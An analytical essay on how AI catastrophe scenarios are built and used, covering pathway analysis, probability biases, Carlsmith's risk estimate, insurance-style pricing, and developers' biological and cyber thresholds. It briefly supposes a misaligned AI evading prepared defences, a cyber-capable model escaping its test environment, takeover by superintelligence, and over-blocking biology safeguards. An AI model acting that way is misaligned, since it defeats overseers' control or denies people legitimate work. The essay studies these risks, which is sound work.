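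### Following a pathway past each barrier

People who argue that nanotechnology could cause extinction often skip the steps between moving atoms and killing everyone. Pathway-and-barrier analysis is meant to prevent this by dividing a scenario into steps and examining what could stop each one.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* breaks each of six risks into a hazard, an event and a consequence. In its biological example, the hazard is an AI tool that can design biological agents, the event is the release of one, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Developers could reduce the hazard by limiting what the tool can do, and public health officials could limit the harm after a release. The paper treats a tool's abilities as a hazard even though they have good uses, just as a safety engineer would treat the fuel in a factory.

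The method works less well for a sudden loss of control. In that case the hazard is a superintelligent AI and the consequence is human extinction, but people who argue for this risk rarely explain the physical steps between the two. Ze Shen Chin, who wrote the paper, had to take those steps from a fictional scenario in which an AI creates biological weapons and drones. Almost all the barriers apply before such an AI exists, such as halting development when systems approach dangerous levels of automated research.

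Chin also gives a historical precedent for each risk, but the precedents were far smaller than a catastrophe. The 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States killed five people and infected 17 others. The Stuxnet computer worm reportedly disabled about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges in 2010. These cases are evidence that somebody can release a pathogen or use a computer to damage machinery, but not that the harm could grow a million times larger. Chin acknowledges that the paper follows only one scenario for each risk and doesn't estimate any probabilities.

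Sienicki and Sienicki extend the chain to cover survival and recovery. In their example, something that AI does or helps people do has serious real-world effects, the effects spread widely, and attempts to stop them fail, causing a catastrophe for civilisation. The catastrophe becomes existential only if whatever would let people preserve or rebuild a worthwhile future also fails. They insist that each step needs its own evidence, because evidence for one doesn't automatically support the others.

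To show that an AI could cause extinction with nanotechnology, a study would have to show separately that the machines are physically possible, that the AI could get them built, that they would spread before people could respond, and that they would reach everybody. The IBM experiment supports only part of the first claim. Similarly, RAND's team thought pathogens could be highly lethal but couldn't establish that they would kill isolated communities.

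Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish extinction from the irreversible collapse of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment. Disempowerment could happen gradually, without any disaster, and the isolated communities that matter so much in RAND's study would do little to prevent it.

Barriers can fail together, which makes it easy to overestimate how much protection they give. As an invented example, suppose disease surveillance and emergency communications each have a 10% chance of failing in a crisis. If the failures were independent, both would fail 1% of the time. But suppose half of the surveillance failures come from a cyberattack that also disables communications, and communications fail in 10% of the other half. Communications would then fail in 55% of surveillance failures, so both would fail 5.5% of the time. An AI that deliberately attacked both could raise that chance further.

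Sienicki and Sienicki also represent the problem of control as a gap:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t).

Here C_AI is the ability of AI systems to have important effects at time t, and C_control is people's ability to understand, limit and interrupt those systems. The gap between them widens if C_AI grows faster than C_control. But neither quantity has an agreed unit, so nobody can yet calculate the gap, and a widening gap wouldn't necessarily mean disaster if existing safeguards had plenty of margin. The gap is shorthand for a question that people would still have to answer for each system and pathway.

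A big advantage of barriers near the end of a pathway is that they may work regardless of who started it. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* argues that if people could stop a superintelligence whenever it tried to do harm, they would also be protected from criminals, hostile states and companies using one to seize power. Stopping it would be difficult, because the defenders would have to block every serious attempt by a system much more capable than they are.

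### Publishing a convincing route

The more detail a study gives about such a pathway, the more it could help somebody who wants to follow it. Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help somebody cause it. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore describe conditions and barriers but leave out methods of causing damage, and RAND's public accounts give overall quantities without instructions.

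Such omissions, like the vagueness that Nielsen wants to preserve, make the published evidence look more reassuring than it is. Suppose researchers examine ten routes, find that two would work, and publish only the eight that wouldn't. Readers who see only the failures might reasonably but wrongly conclude that extinction is infeasible. But someone who claims to know a route and refuses to describe it could also be mistaken, and outsiders can't check, so secrecy doesn't make the claim more credible.

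Biologists have faced this problem before. By 2011, two research groups had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board first recommended that the papers leave out important details, but a few months later it supported publishing revised versions. Supporters of publication thought the findings would help scientists watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses, while opponents feared that somebody would copy the work. Publishing a pathogen's mutations is harder to judge than publishing a general warning, because mostly the same details help defenders and attackers.

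Scientists who warned about mirror bacteria in 2024 had a better opportunity because nobody could yet make such an organism. They could explain why it might be dangerous while there was still time to discourage the research that would lead to it. They also had to persuade other scientists to give up work that might be valuable, which would have been difficult without publishing much of their reasoning.

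A small group of reviewers could read the dangerous details of an AI scenario and publish only their judgement of how hard each step would be. This would be better than asking the public to trust a single author, but the reviewers could share the same blind spots, and outside experts couldn't correct them. Trials of whether AI helps people do dangerous biological work face a similar choice about what to release. Work on barriers to extinction is easier to publish, because researchers can study how quickly a country would detect a new disease, or how long an island could feed itself, without telling anyone how to make a pathogen.

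## How detailed scenarios change probability estimates

Even a scenario that reveals nothing dangerous can mislead people, because a detailed story changes how likely they think its ending is. Psychologists have found that adding details to an event can make it seem more likely, even though they can only make it less likely, and that people working from an incomplete list of causes barely notice what is missing. So a sceptic who asks how AI would kill everyone may worry too much if someone replies with a convincing story, and too little if nobody does.

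### The invasion of Poland

In July 1982, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations sometime in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that both a Soviet invasion of Poland and this suspension of relations would happen that year.

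An invasion and a suspension together can't be more likely than a suspension for any reason. But the forecasters who read about Poland gave an average probability of 0.47%, while the others gave 0.14%. (These are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.) Tversky and Kahneman, who published the results in 1983, called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. They thought it happened because people find it easier to judge how likely an effect would be if its cause occurred than to judge how likely both are. An invasion would have made a suspension of relations quite likely, and the forecasters' answers shifted towards that higher probability.

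The effect was smaller for a question about whether American oil consumption would fall by 30%. The average estimate rose from 0.22% to 0.36% when the question also mentioned a dramatic increase in oil prices. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that anyone who imagines a big fall in consumption thinks of high prices anyway. They found that mentioning a cause or motive tends to raise people's estimates when it explains the outcome well, seems fairly likely in itself and doesn't come to mind immediately. Writers of AI scenarios look for causes like these, since an unlikely or obvious cause makes a poor story.

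Adding a motive has the same effect. Students read about a businessman under police investigation, and 23% thought it more likely that he had killed an employee than that he was a drug addict. When the question said that he had killed the employee to stop him talking to the police, the figure was 50%. "An AI kills people to stop them switching it off" may well sound more likely than "an AI kills people", although it excludes killings for any other reason.

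The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many such biases disappear when researchers ask about frequencies instead of probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman had noticed a similar effect when they asked students what percentage of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. 65% of the students gave a higher figure for the combination, but only 25% did when the question was how many out of 100 men. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, has some sympathy for Gigerenzer's approach but much less for his attempt to discredit the original findings. That seems right, because changing the wording reduces the error without removing it. The remedy is also hard to apply to AI, since people can picture a hundred men much more easily than a hundred Earths.

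Another objection is that no forecaster in Istanbul saw both questions, so none of them contradicted themselves. A reader of *Conjunction Fallacy*, a LessWrong post, pointed out that when people give a detailed event a higher probability than a bare one, we still don't know which estimate is wrong. The forecasters who said 0.14% may not have thought of Poland, in which case mentioning it corrected a mistake. That can't be the whole explanation, because 58% of students made the same error when they compared two statements about one man side by side. They thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack.

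Still, the objection matters for AI, because readers whose estimates rise after a takeover story can't easily tell whether they learned about a route they had overlooked or were just swayed by a well-made story. Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination, showing that an outcome was feasible and setting bounds on its probability. For instance, a catastrophe is at least as likely as any one story that ends in it. But they warned that relying mainly on scenarios to assess probability could be highly misleading.

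### The car that wouldn't start

People can also underestimate a risk because nobody has shown them all of its causes. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied this with a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the things that could go wrong into branches. Theirs showed why a car might fail to start, with branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems and vandalism, plus one for "all other problems".

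Students who saw the whole tree attributed about 8% of failures to "all other problems" and 39% to the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. Another group saw a tree without those three branches. The missing failures now belonged under "all other problems", so this group should have assigned that branch about 47%, but they assigned it 14%. Experienced mechanics who saw a shortened tree did better, but they still raised their figure for "all other problems" by only about half as much as they should have.

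Fischhoff and colleagues also found that splitting a branch in two made people think it was more important. Adding detail to the branches made little difference, so people's judgments depended mostly on which causes had their own branch.

The study had a practical purpose, because engineers were using fault trees to estimate the risk of nuclear accidents and might have left out important pathways. In 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama started a serious fire while using a candle to check for air leaks, a cause that someone drawing a fault tree could easily miss.

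In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations for the error. People may not think of the missing causes, may be unsure what "all other problems" covers, or may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, Fox and Clemen (2005) argued that explanations of this kind aren't enough. They proposed that people start by giving every listed category an equal share of the probability and then adjust too little. In their five studies, people who knew more about a subject showed less of this bias, but top experts in decision analysis still showed it.

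Nobody has experienced an AI catastrophe, so expertise may not help much in estimating its probability. Suppose a list of ways that AI could cause extinction names nuclear war, pathogens, greenhouse gases and "anything else". A reader who starts by giving each item the same probability will give "anything else" 25%. If the list named nine routes, the same reader would give "anything else" 10%. Some of that drop is justified, because the longer list covers more, but its size depends on how the writer happened to divide the routes.

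This makes RAND's study of three routes to extinction easy to misread. Readers who learn that those routes would be difficult can forget to ask how much of the risk lies elsewhere. Pathway-and-barrier analysis has the same problem when it covers only one pathway for each risk. Yudkowsky avoids the problem by arguing about outcomes without listing routes, although anyone who lists the ways that control could fail is also drawing a fault tree.

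### Carlsmith's six claims

Joseph Carlsmith tried to make his estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI by 2070 depend less on how appealing the overall story was. He gave each of the six claims in his argument a probability, assuming the earlier claims were true, and multiplied the six probabilities together.

| Claim | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People will be able to build, at a reasonable cost, highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand power | 65% | 65% |
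| People will have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power against their makers' wishes will be much harder to build than attractive ones that will | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems will seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | 5.4% |
| The result will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

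This method prevents the conjunction fallacy, because adding a claim cannot raise the overall probability. *Threat Model Literature Review* explains that Carlsmith regarded 5% as a lower bound and would have added a couple of percentage points, since a catastrophe could happen even if one of his claims were false. *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of his report, notes that he raised his estimate to more than 10% a year later.

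Critics think multiplying a long chain of probabilities tends to produce numbers that are too low, an error they call the multiple-stage fallacy. One cause is that people rarely feel sure enough of a claim to give it a probability near 100%. Suppose each of six claims really has a 95% chance of being true, given the ones before it, but a cautious forecaster says 85%. The product should be 74%, but the forecaster gets 38%. With twelve claims, the forecaster would get 14% instead of 54%.

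Forecasters can also forget how much the earlier steps, if they happen, should change their estimates for the later ones. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver described six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. At 50% for each, his chance was about 2%. Trump won, which proves little by itself because events with a 2% chance do happen. But a candidate who has survived five stages is stronger than he looked at the start, and should have much better than even odds at the sixth.

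Carlsmith estimated each probability assuming that the earlier claims were true, so he avoided this mistake, at least formally. His estimate is more vulnerable to the problem of missing branches. For example, an AI system could seize power even if only one reckless company had wanted to build it. His claim about strong incentives would then be false, but the catastrophe would still happen.

In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli Lifland suggested that people might give higher estimates of the risk if they asked what would have to happen to reach a state in which a catastrophe was extremely unlikely, rather than asking, as Carlsmith does, what would have to happen for AI to cause one. He compared this to Nate Soares's complaint that it might be more natural to treat the risk as disjunctive, meaning that any one of several failures would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

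A risk estimate can depend heavily on whether the scenario lists the steps to a catastrophe or the steps to a good outcome. If a good outcome needs five things to go right, and each has an 80% chance given the others before it, its probability is only 33%. Somebody could put the risk of catastrophe at 5% using Carlsmith's chain and 67% using a chain of things that must go right, without noticing that the two answers conflict. Tversky and Kahneman described a similar bias. People who judge by scenarios tend to give a higher probability to an outcome that takes a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, than to an equally probable outcome that could happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan failing. A plan with ten steps that each have a 95% chance of working will fail 40% of the time.

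One critic of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* first guessed that the multiple-stage fallacy explained why Carlsmith's estimate was so much lower than the critic's own. But the critic's more basic worry was that people in effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) had a record of publishing estimates of AI risk that were too low.

Soares put the risk at about 77% or more, based on three claims. He gave 85% to the claim that people would be able to build such systems by 2070, 95% to a claim about the difficulty of making them safe, and 95% to the claim that catastrophe would follow. Carlsmith's six claims, grouped roughly to match these three, have probabilities of 65%, 32% and 25%. Grouping claims doesn't change their product, so the gap comes from the probabilities the two chose. Carlsmith might have given higher figures if he had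 considered only three claims, but it's hard to believe that this alone would turn 25% into 95%. Soares also thought such a large gap must reflect a real disagreement about AI.

Carlsmith's method is still a good check against judging a scenario likely because it makes an appealing story. But his 5% is best read as an estimate for one branch of a fault tree, and people who quote it as the whole risk leave out the "all other problems" branch.

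### Writing stories and pricing them

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one group of people should write detailed stories about AI disasters and another should estimate how likely and how costly each disaster would be. The paper divides disasters into those that people have observed, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. Writing scenarios moves disasters from unimagined to imagined, and an imagined disaster becomes an observed one if it happens. The paper's model assumes that nobody forgets anything.

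Their mathematics comes from insurance. Disasters of a given type arrive at random, and each causes a loss of random size. If N(t) disasters have happened by time t, and the losses are Z₁, Z₂ and so on, the total loss is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t).

If λ is the average number of disasters a year and ξ is the average loss from each, the expected loss is λξ a year. An analyst can calculate this for each type of disaster and add the results. For observed disasters, λ is the number that have happened divided by the number of years, and ξ is the average of the losses. For imagined disasters, underwriters (people who assess risks for insurers) estimate both.

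An analyst who relies on history will miss most of the imagined disasters. Suppose this analyst would notice a given type anyway with probability π. On average, the analyst's estimate then falls short of the one that includes imagined events by

(1 − π)λξ

for each imagined type. An analyst who never thinks beyond history has a π of zero and misses the whole amount. If people get better at noticing such risks without any formal programme, π rises, so Carpenter and colleagues expect organised speculation to be most useful early on.

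Insurers in the United States already use detailed scenarios to estimate losses from terrorism. The government has asked them to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that spreads radioactive material over part of Atlanta. The scenario specifies the street corner, the time of the explosion and the wind direction, because insurers need these details to work out which buildings and workers they would have to pay for. Detail therefore helps insurers estimate the size of a loss, even though each extra detail makes the exact event less likely.

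Carpenter and colleagues also want stories to include at least one point where a different action by a person or machine would have prevented the disaster. In one of their examples, a terrorist uses AI to help make a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway. Security agencies can use the written scenario to look for ways to interrupt such an attack, for example by watching for suspicious requests to AI systems or checking laboratories' supplies.

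The writers and underwriters work separately because a frightening story could lead a regulator to ban or delay AI for no good reason. A writer tries to make a story coherent and believable, which can make it seem more likely than it is. Underwriters who had no part in writing it can more easily say that it would almost never happen. Separation may also help the writers, who might avoid stories that are hard to price if they had to price them themselves.

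But having different people write the scenarios and estimate the probabilities isn't enough. The story about Poland still affected the estimates of the forecasters in Istanbul, although they hadn't written it and many had professional experience with scenarios. In the part of their model about exaggerated stories, Carpenter and colleagues assume that underwriters make smaller errors about frequency as the imagined disaster gets bigger. They don't explain how underwriters would do this, beyond saying that it would probably depend on experience, expertise and capacity.

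A simple precaution would be to have some underwriters estimate the chance of the outcome without seeing the story. If their estimate was lower than the other group's estimate for the full story, at least one group would have made a mistake. The two groups could then discuss whether the story included a cause that the first group had overlooked or was just persuasive.

### Three invented disasters

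An invented example shows how large the two errors could be. Suppose there are three types of AI disaster, with these true rates and losses:

| Type of disaster | Rate per year | Loss each time | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/50 | $10 billion | $0.2 billion |
| B | 1/100 | $40 billion | $0.4 billion |
| C | 1/200 | $200 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Total | | | $1.6 billion |

If only A has ever happened, an analyst who relies on history will expect losses of $0.2 billion a year, an eighth of the true figure. If the disasters arrive independently, there is about a 30% chance that a 50-year period will include at least one occurrence of A but neither B nor C.

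The analyst would also underestimate how much losses vary. With these fixed losses, the variance for each type is its rate times the square of its loss. The standard deviation is about $15 billion a year for all three types together but about $1.4 billion for A alone, so an insurer who planned only for A would hold far too little in reserve.

Now suppose the underwriters estimate all three types correctly but then read a vivid story about C and triple its rate to 3/200. The expected loss from C rises to $3 billion a year, and the total rises to $3.6 billion. That total is $2 billion too high, a larger error in dollars than ignoring the imagined disasters, which made the estimate from history $1.4 billion too low.

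Carpenter and colleagues write that even biased speculation is better than none if it produces new scenarios. By this measure, that isn't always true. Including B and C gives a closer estimate than history only if the story raises C's rate by a factor of less than 2.4. The factor was about 3.4 in the question about Poland and 1.6 in the one about oil, so it could fall on either side, although nobody knows whether an AI story would have a similar effect on underwriters. (In those questions, the factor compares two groups' estimates, not an estimate with the truth.)

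The larger error may be the less harmful one. If unnecessary preparation costs little and being unprepared is ruinous, $3.6 billion may be a safer number to plan around than $0.2 billion. The higher number may not be safer, though, if it leads a government to ban a technology that would have saved many lives.

### When the loss is everyone

An insurer can pay for damage to a city, but after extinction nobody would be left to pay or be paid. The model also works only if the average loss is finite. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, any probability above zero makes the expected loss infinite, whatever the other numbers are. Carpenter and colleagues warn against this reasoning because it would let one imagined story justify the harshest possible regulation.

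Even if we give the loss a finite value, the expected loss depends almost entirely on which annual rate an underwriter chooses. If we value each of eight billion lives at $10 million, the loss is $80 quadrillion. At a rate of one in a million per year, the expected loss is $80 billion a year, or 50 times the total from the three invented disasters. At one in a billion, it is $80 million a year. No underwriter has a record of distinguishing between such rates.

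Human extinction also couldn't be treated as an observed disaster. The model estimates the rate of an observed disaster by counting how often it has happened, but the count for extinction will be zero whenever anyone is alive to count. Underwriters would have to rely on smaller disasters and studies of particular steps, and would never find out whether their final estimate was right.

Carpenter and colleagues assume that each type of disaster arrives at a constant rate, regardless of what happened before. AI systems are improving quickly, so the rates for AI disasters could change a lot within a few years. The researchers accept that real attacks may come in clusters after somebody discovers a new weakness, and that one disaster may cause another. They think more complicated versions of the model could handle this, but these would need estimates of how the risks affect each other, which might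 be even harder to obtain than the rates.

Adding up the risks also only works if the events don't overlap. Ten stories about an AI that escapes and then attacks people may describe ten versions of one disaster, and an analyst who estimated the probability of each separately could count much of the risk ten times. Fischhoff and colleagues' finding about split branches suggests that people wouldn't correct for this by themselves.

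By design, the model covers only sudden losses and excludes slow changes in risk. It suits a bomb or a pandemic, but is much less suited to Kulveit and colleagues' gradual disempowerment, because there may be no single event for an underwriter to price.

A misaligned AI might also read the stories. It could then avoid the disasters people had prepared for and choose one nobody had imagined. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some of the speculation secret from such systems. They accept that this could make it harder for researchers to share their work.

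## Scenarios turned into capability tests and safety thresholds

AI developers mostly use scenarios to decide what to test. Given a scenario in which someone uses AI to start a plague, a developer can test whether its newest model would help with the hardest part of the plan. If the model would help, or even might, the developer's own policy calls for stronger safeguards. The developer doesn't need to estimate how often such a plague would happen or how much it would cost, as an underwriter would.

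### From a plague to a rule

For the scenario of the doomsday cultist who wants help with a virus, a developer looks for the step, from designing the virus to releasing it, where most would-be attackers would fail. Testing whether the model can help with pathogens at all would be too vague, since any biology textbook helps a little.

The choice of which step to test matters, as an invented example shows. Suppose an attack has three steps, and the attacker has a 90% chance of completing the easiest, 50% the next and 10% the hardest, each assuming the earlier steps succeeded. The chance of completing all three is 4.5%. A model that made the easiest step certain would raise this to 5%, while one that raised the hardest step from 10% to 30% would triple it to 13.5%. A tester who looked only at the easiest step would find a lot of help that added almost no danger.

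The hardest step depends on who is attempting the attack. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes thresholds for two kinds of attacker. A model reaches CB-1 (for "chemical and biological") if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known type of weapon with serious potential for catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it to develop a new weapon from start to finish without one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. Crossing CB-1 would let more people attempt an attack, while crossing CB-2 would expand what the most capable attackers could attempt.

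For known biological weapons, Anthropic uses four tests: two long planning tasks in virology, an exam with questions about images, and an exercise in getting designs past the checks that DNA companies run on orders. The company sets a score on each test that it treats as notable. On the exam, this is the experts' average of 22%, and Mythos 5.1 scored 58%. On the planning tasks, it is 0.80, and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. In the screening exercise, the model met every criterion for only one of ten pathogens, well short of the notable score. Anthropic plans to retire that exercise because it doubts that the scores indicate whether a design would work in a real organism.

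If a model may have crossed CB-1, Anthropic adds safeguards that would obstruct the cultist at different points. Classifiers, separate programs that monitor conversations as they happen, block dangerous requests, and only approved users can get exemptions. The company also pays people to report ways around the safeguards. It guards the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because a thief could use them to run the model without any classifier.

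The rule can apply without proof of danger. In 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a set of safeguards called ASL-3 because it couldn't rule out that the model gave enough help to require them, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025).

### Trials with people

Exam results don't show what a person could do with a model's help. RAND studied this with a planning exercise that Mouton, Lucas and Guest published in 2024. As Carpenter and colleagues describe it, teams of researchers planned a biological attack while playing the role of hostile non-state groups. Having a large language model (LLM, the type of AI behind chatbots) made little difference to whether they could develop a viable weapon. But the teams only had to write plans, and they used models that are now several generations old. Carpenter and colleagues also wonder whether the same teams would later have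 settled on a deadlier weapon, or found other ways to do mass harm with an LLM.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, they gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together model how someone would make a virus (a type used in gene therapy) from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Neither group received training in techniques or guidance on which materials to use.

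The main measure was how many people finished the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with LLMs (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) did so. In the LLM group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, although chance could plausibly explain the gap. The LLM group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked.

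Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues decided after the trial to combine the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. It estimated that an LLM multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74, a reduction of about a quarter, to 2.62. The estimated probability that LLMs help at all was 85.5%.

For the three core tasks together, its estimate was a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Since 6.6% of internet users finished, this ratio implies that about 8.7% would finish with an LLM, with a range from 4.5% to 15.5%.

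People who think the danger is exaggerated can quote the 5.2% and those who are worried the 1.4, but neither figure shows whether current models are safe or dangerous.

The trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the LLM group to finish the core tasks. With so few successes, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Developers have since released much stronger models, and people may have become better at using LLMs. In the trial, 40% of the LLM group never uploaded a picture to a model, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

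But the trial left out much of what an attacker would have to do. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory, didn't have to obtain any materials, and worked on separate tasks, some simplified. Someone who completed those tasks might still be unable to set up a laboratory and carry out a whole project. Even a person who made a dangerous pathogen would still be a long way from causing a pandemic, let alone extinction.

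The result also applies only to novices. In September 2026, Anthropic said that it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. An LLM might be more useful to scientists than to novices, because scientists know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer.

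Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. The nearest newer evidence is a planning exercise with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic ran with Frontier Design Group. Five biologists with doctorates each worked with an LLM expert for 16 hours on a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease, and three were general microbiologists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who gave a rating thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

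Anthropic and Frontier Design Group concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise in this case. That may be right, but there were only five teams, and all of them had the model, so nobody measured how large the gap between generalists and specialists would have been without it.

### Anthropic's biological thresholds

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. The model's *System Card* (2026) treats it as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had judged Mythos 5.1 to be below CB-2. It reasoned that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and hadn't improved on several of the weaknesses behind that judgement.

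Those weaknesses were a lack of new ideas, poor strategic judgement, overconfidence, and mistakes that only an expert would probably catch. Expert testers found that Mythos 5.1 gave optimistic plans and backed down when they challenged it. Some of its figures for doses and yields were guesses. The biologists' median rating for its help was 2 out of 4, which means it saved an expert meaningful time. No expert has yet given any Claude model a 4, the level of a world-leading specialist.

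Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2 is reasonable, even though generalists using the model came close to matching specialists in the crop exercise. To reach CB-2, the model would have to replace a specialist throughout the work, including testing and delivering a weapon, and a plan to protect crops is weak evidence that it could. The judgement does depend heavily on the impressions of a small number of experts, and Anthropic says it is somewhat uncertain.

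Partly because of that uncertainty, the threshold mattered less than one might expect. Anthropic restricted the model's help with dual-use biology research anyway, as it had with the previous Mythos model, and applied the same expanded safeguards to Opus 5.5. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi had complained that Anthropic gave that earlier release weaker biological safeguards than Fable 5, although Opus 5's virology results looked marginally better. Thezvi asked why Fable needed the stricter classifiers if Opus 5 didn't. Anthropic said Opus 5 had other limitations, such as wasting effort on checking its own work.

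Cautious safeguards also hinder people who do harmless biology. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% because they were stopping too many legitimate requests, though it continued to bar dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. A developer who sets a low threshold to be safe will keep facing pressure to loosen it, and can justify resisting only with evidence about which requests would help an attacker.

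Companies can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold used to cover helping moderately resourced teams with expert support. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' documents, Anthropic rewrote it in terms of replacing world-leading specialists and described the change as a clarification. The new version is more precise, so testers have a better idea of what to look for. It also sounds harder to reach, because a model could greatly help a team of experts without replacing the best specialist in the world. An outsider can't easily tell whether a model that falls below the new threshold would also have fallen below the old one.

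### OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks

OpenAI applies the same method to cyberattacks. The scarce resource in that scenario is people who can find unknown flaws in well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks. In the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, a model is "High" if it removes obstacles to carrying out attacks on a large scale. It is "Critical" if, for example, it can find and exploit serious flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

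In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, models at the High level need sufficient safeguards before release, and those at the Critical level also need them during development.

The earlier trigger makes sense because a cyberattack requires no laboratory. A biological threshold measures how much a model helps a person who still has to do most of the physical work. But a model that can break into well-defended systems by itself could do damage from inside the company that trained it, if an employee misused it or it did something nobody had asked for. It might also use this ability to get out of the test environment. Blocking requests from the public wouldn't prevent any of this, so a scenario about cyberattacks also raises questions about control.

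### Risk scenarios in the EU's code of practice

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their own thresholds and could drop them. The European Union has partly made scenario work a legal requirement. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, roughly those large enough to affect society as a whole. A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply. Signing it is voluntary, but developers who don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements another way.

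Developers who sign the code have to identify the systemic risks from a model and write scenarios for each. They then carry out risk modelling, which *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* quotes the code as defining as a structured process for "specifying pathways through which a systemic risk stemming from a model might materialise". They also test the model, estimate the risk and decide whether it is acceptable, using tiers they define in advance, mostly by what a model can do. Anthropic's separate compliance framework for the code and a similar Californian law includes the CB thresholds.

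The code names four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Signatories therefore have to write scenarios about losing control of a model as well as about people misusing one. The code avoids the usual term "threat modelling" because it has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. Chin's *Dimensional Characterization* argues that the distinction is important because "threat" implies an attacker, and some AI risks don't involve one.

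However, the code lets signatories decide how many scenarios are appropriate and how much detail to give. A company could satisfy the wording with a few vague paragraphs, although it has to report the results to the EU's AI Office, which can ask for more. The code also doesn't define how much biological help is too much, so two companies could test the same ability and set their tiers in different places.

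### Are thresholds a good use of scenarios?

The main advantage of this approach over arguing about whether a superintelligence would find a way to cause disaster is that tests can show a prediction was wrong. Experts and skilled forecasters who predicted the results of Hong and colleagues' trial expected 27% of the LLM group to complete the core tasks, about five times the actual rate. They also expected 12% of the internet group to do so, so much of their error came from underestimating how hard the tasks are, even without an LLM.

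Thresholds also let people agree on what would worry them before a company has a finished model and a reason to release it. A sceptic who thinks no model will ever replace a specialist can still accept the CB-2 threshold, because they expect no model to cross it.

This works only if the company keeps to the agreement. Anthropic sets its thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for catastrophic risks. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests of an earlier model, notes that version 3.0 of the policy, adopted in February 2026, puts less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the critic thezvi argues that the new version broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions, and that its basic design principle is flexibility.

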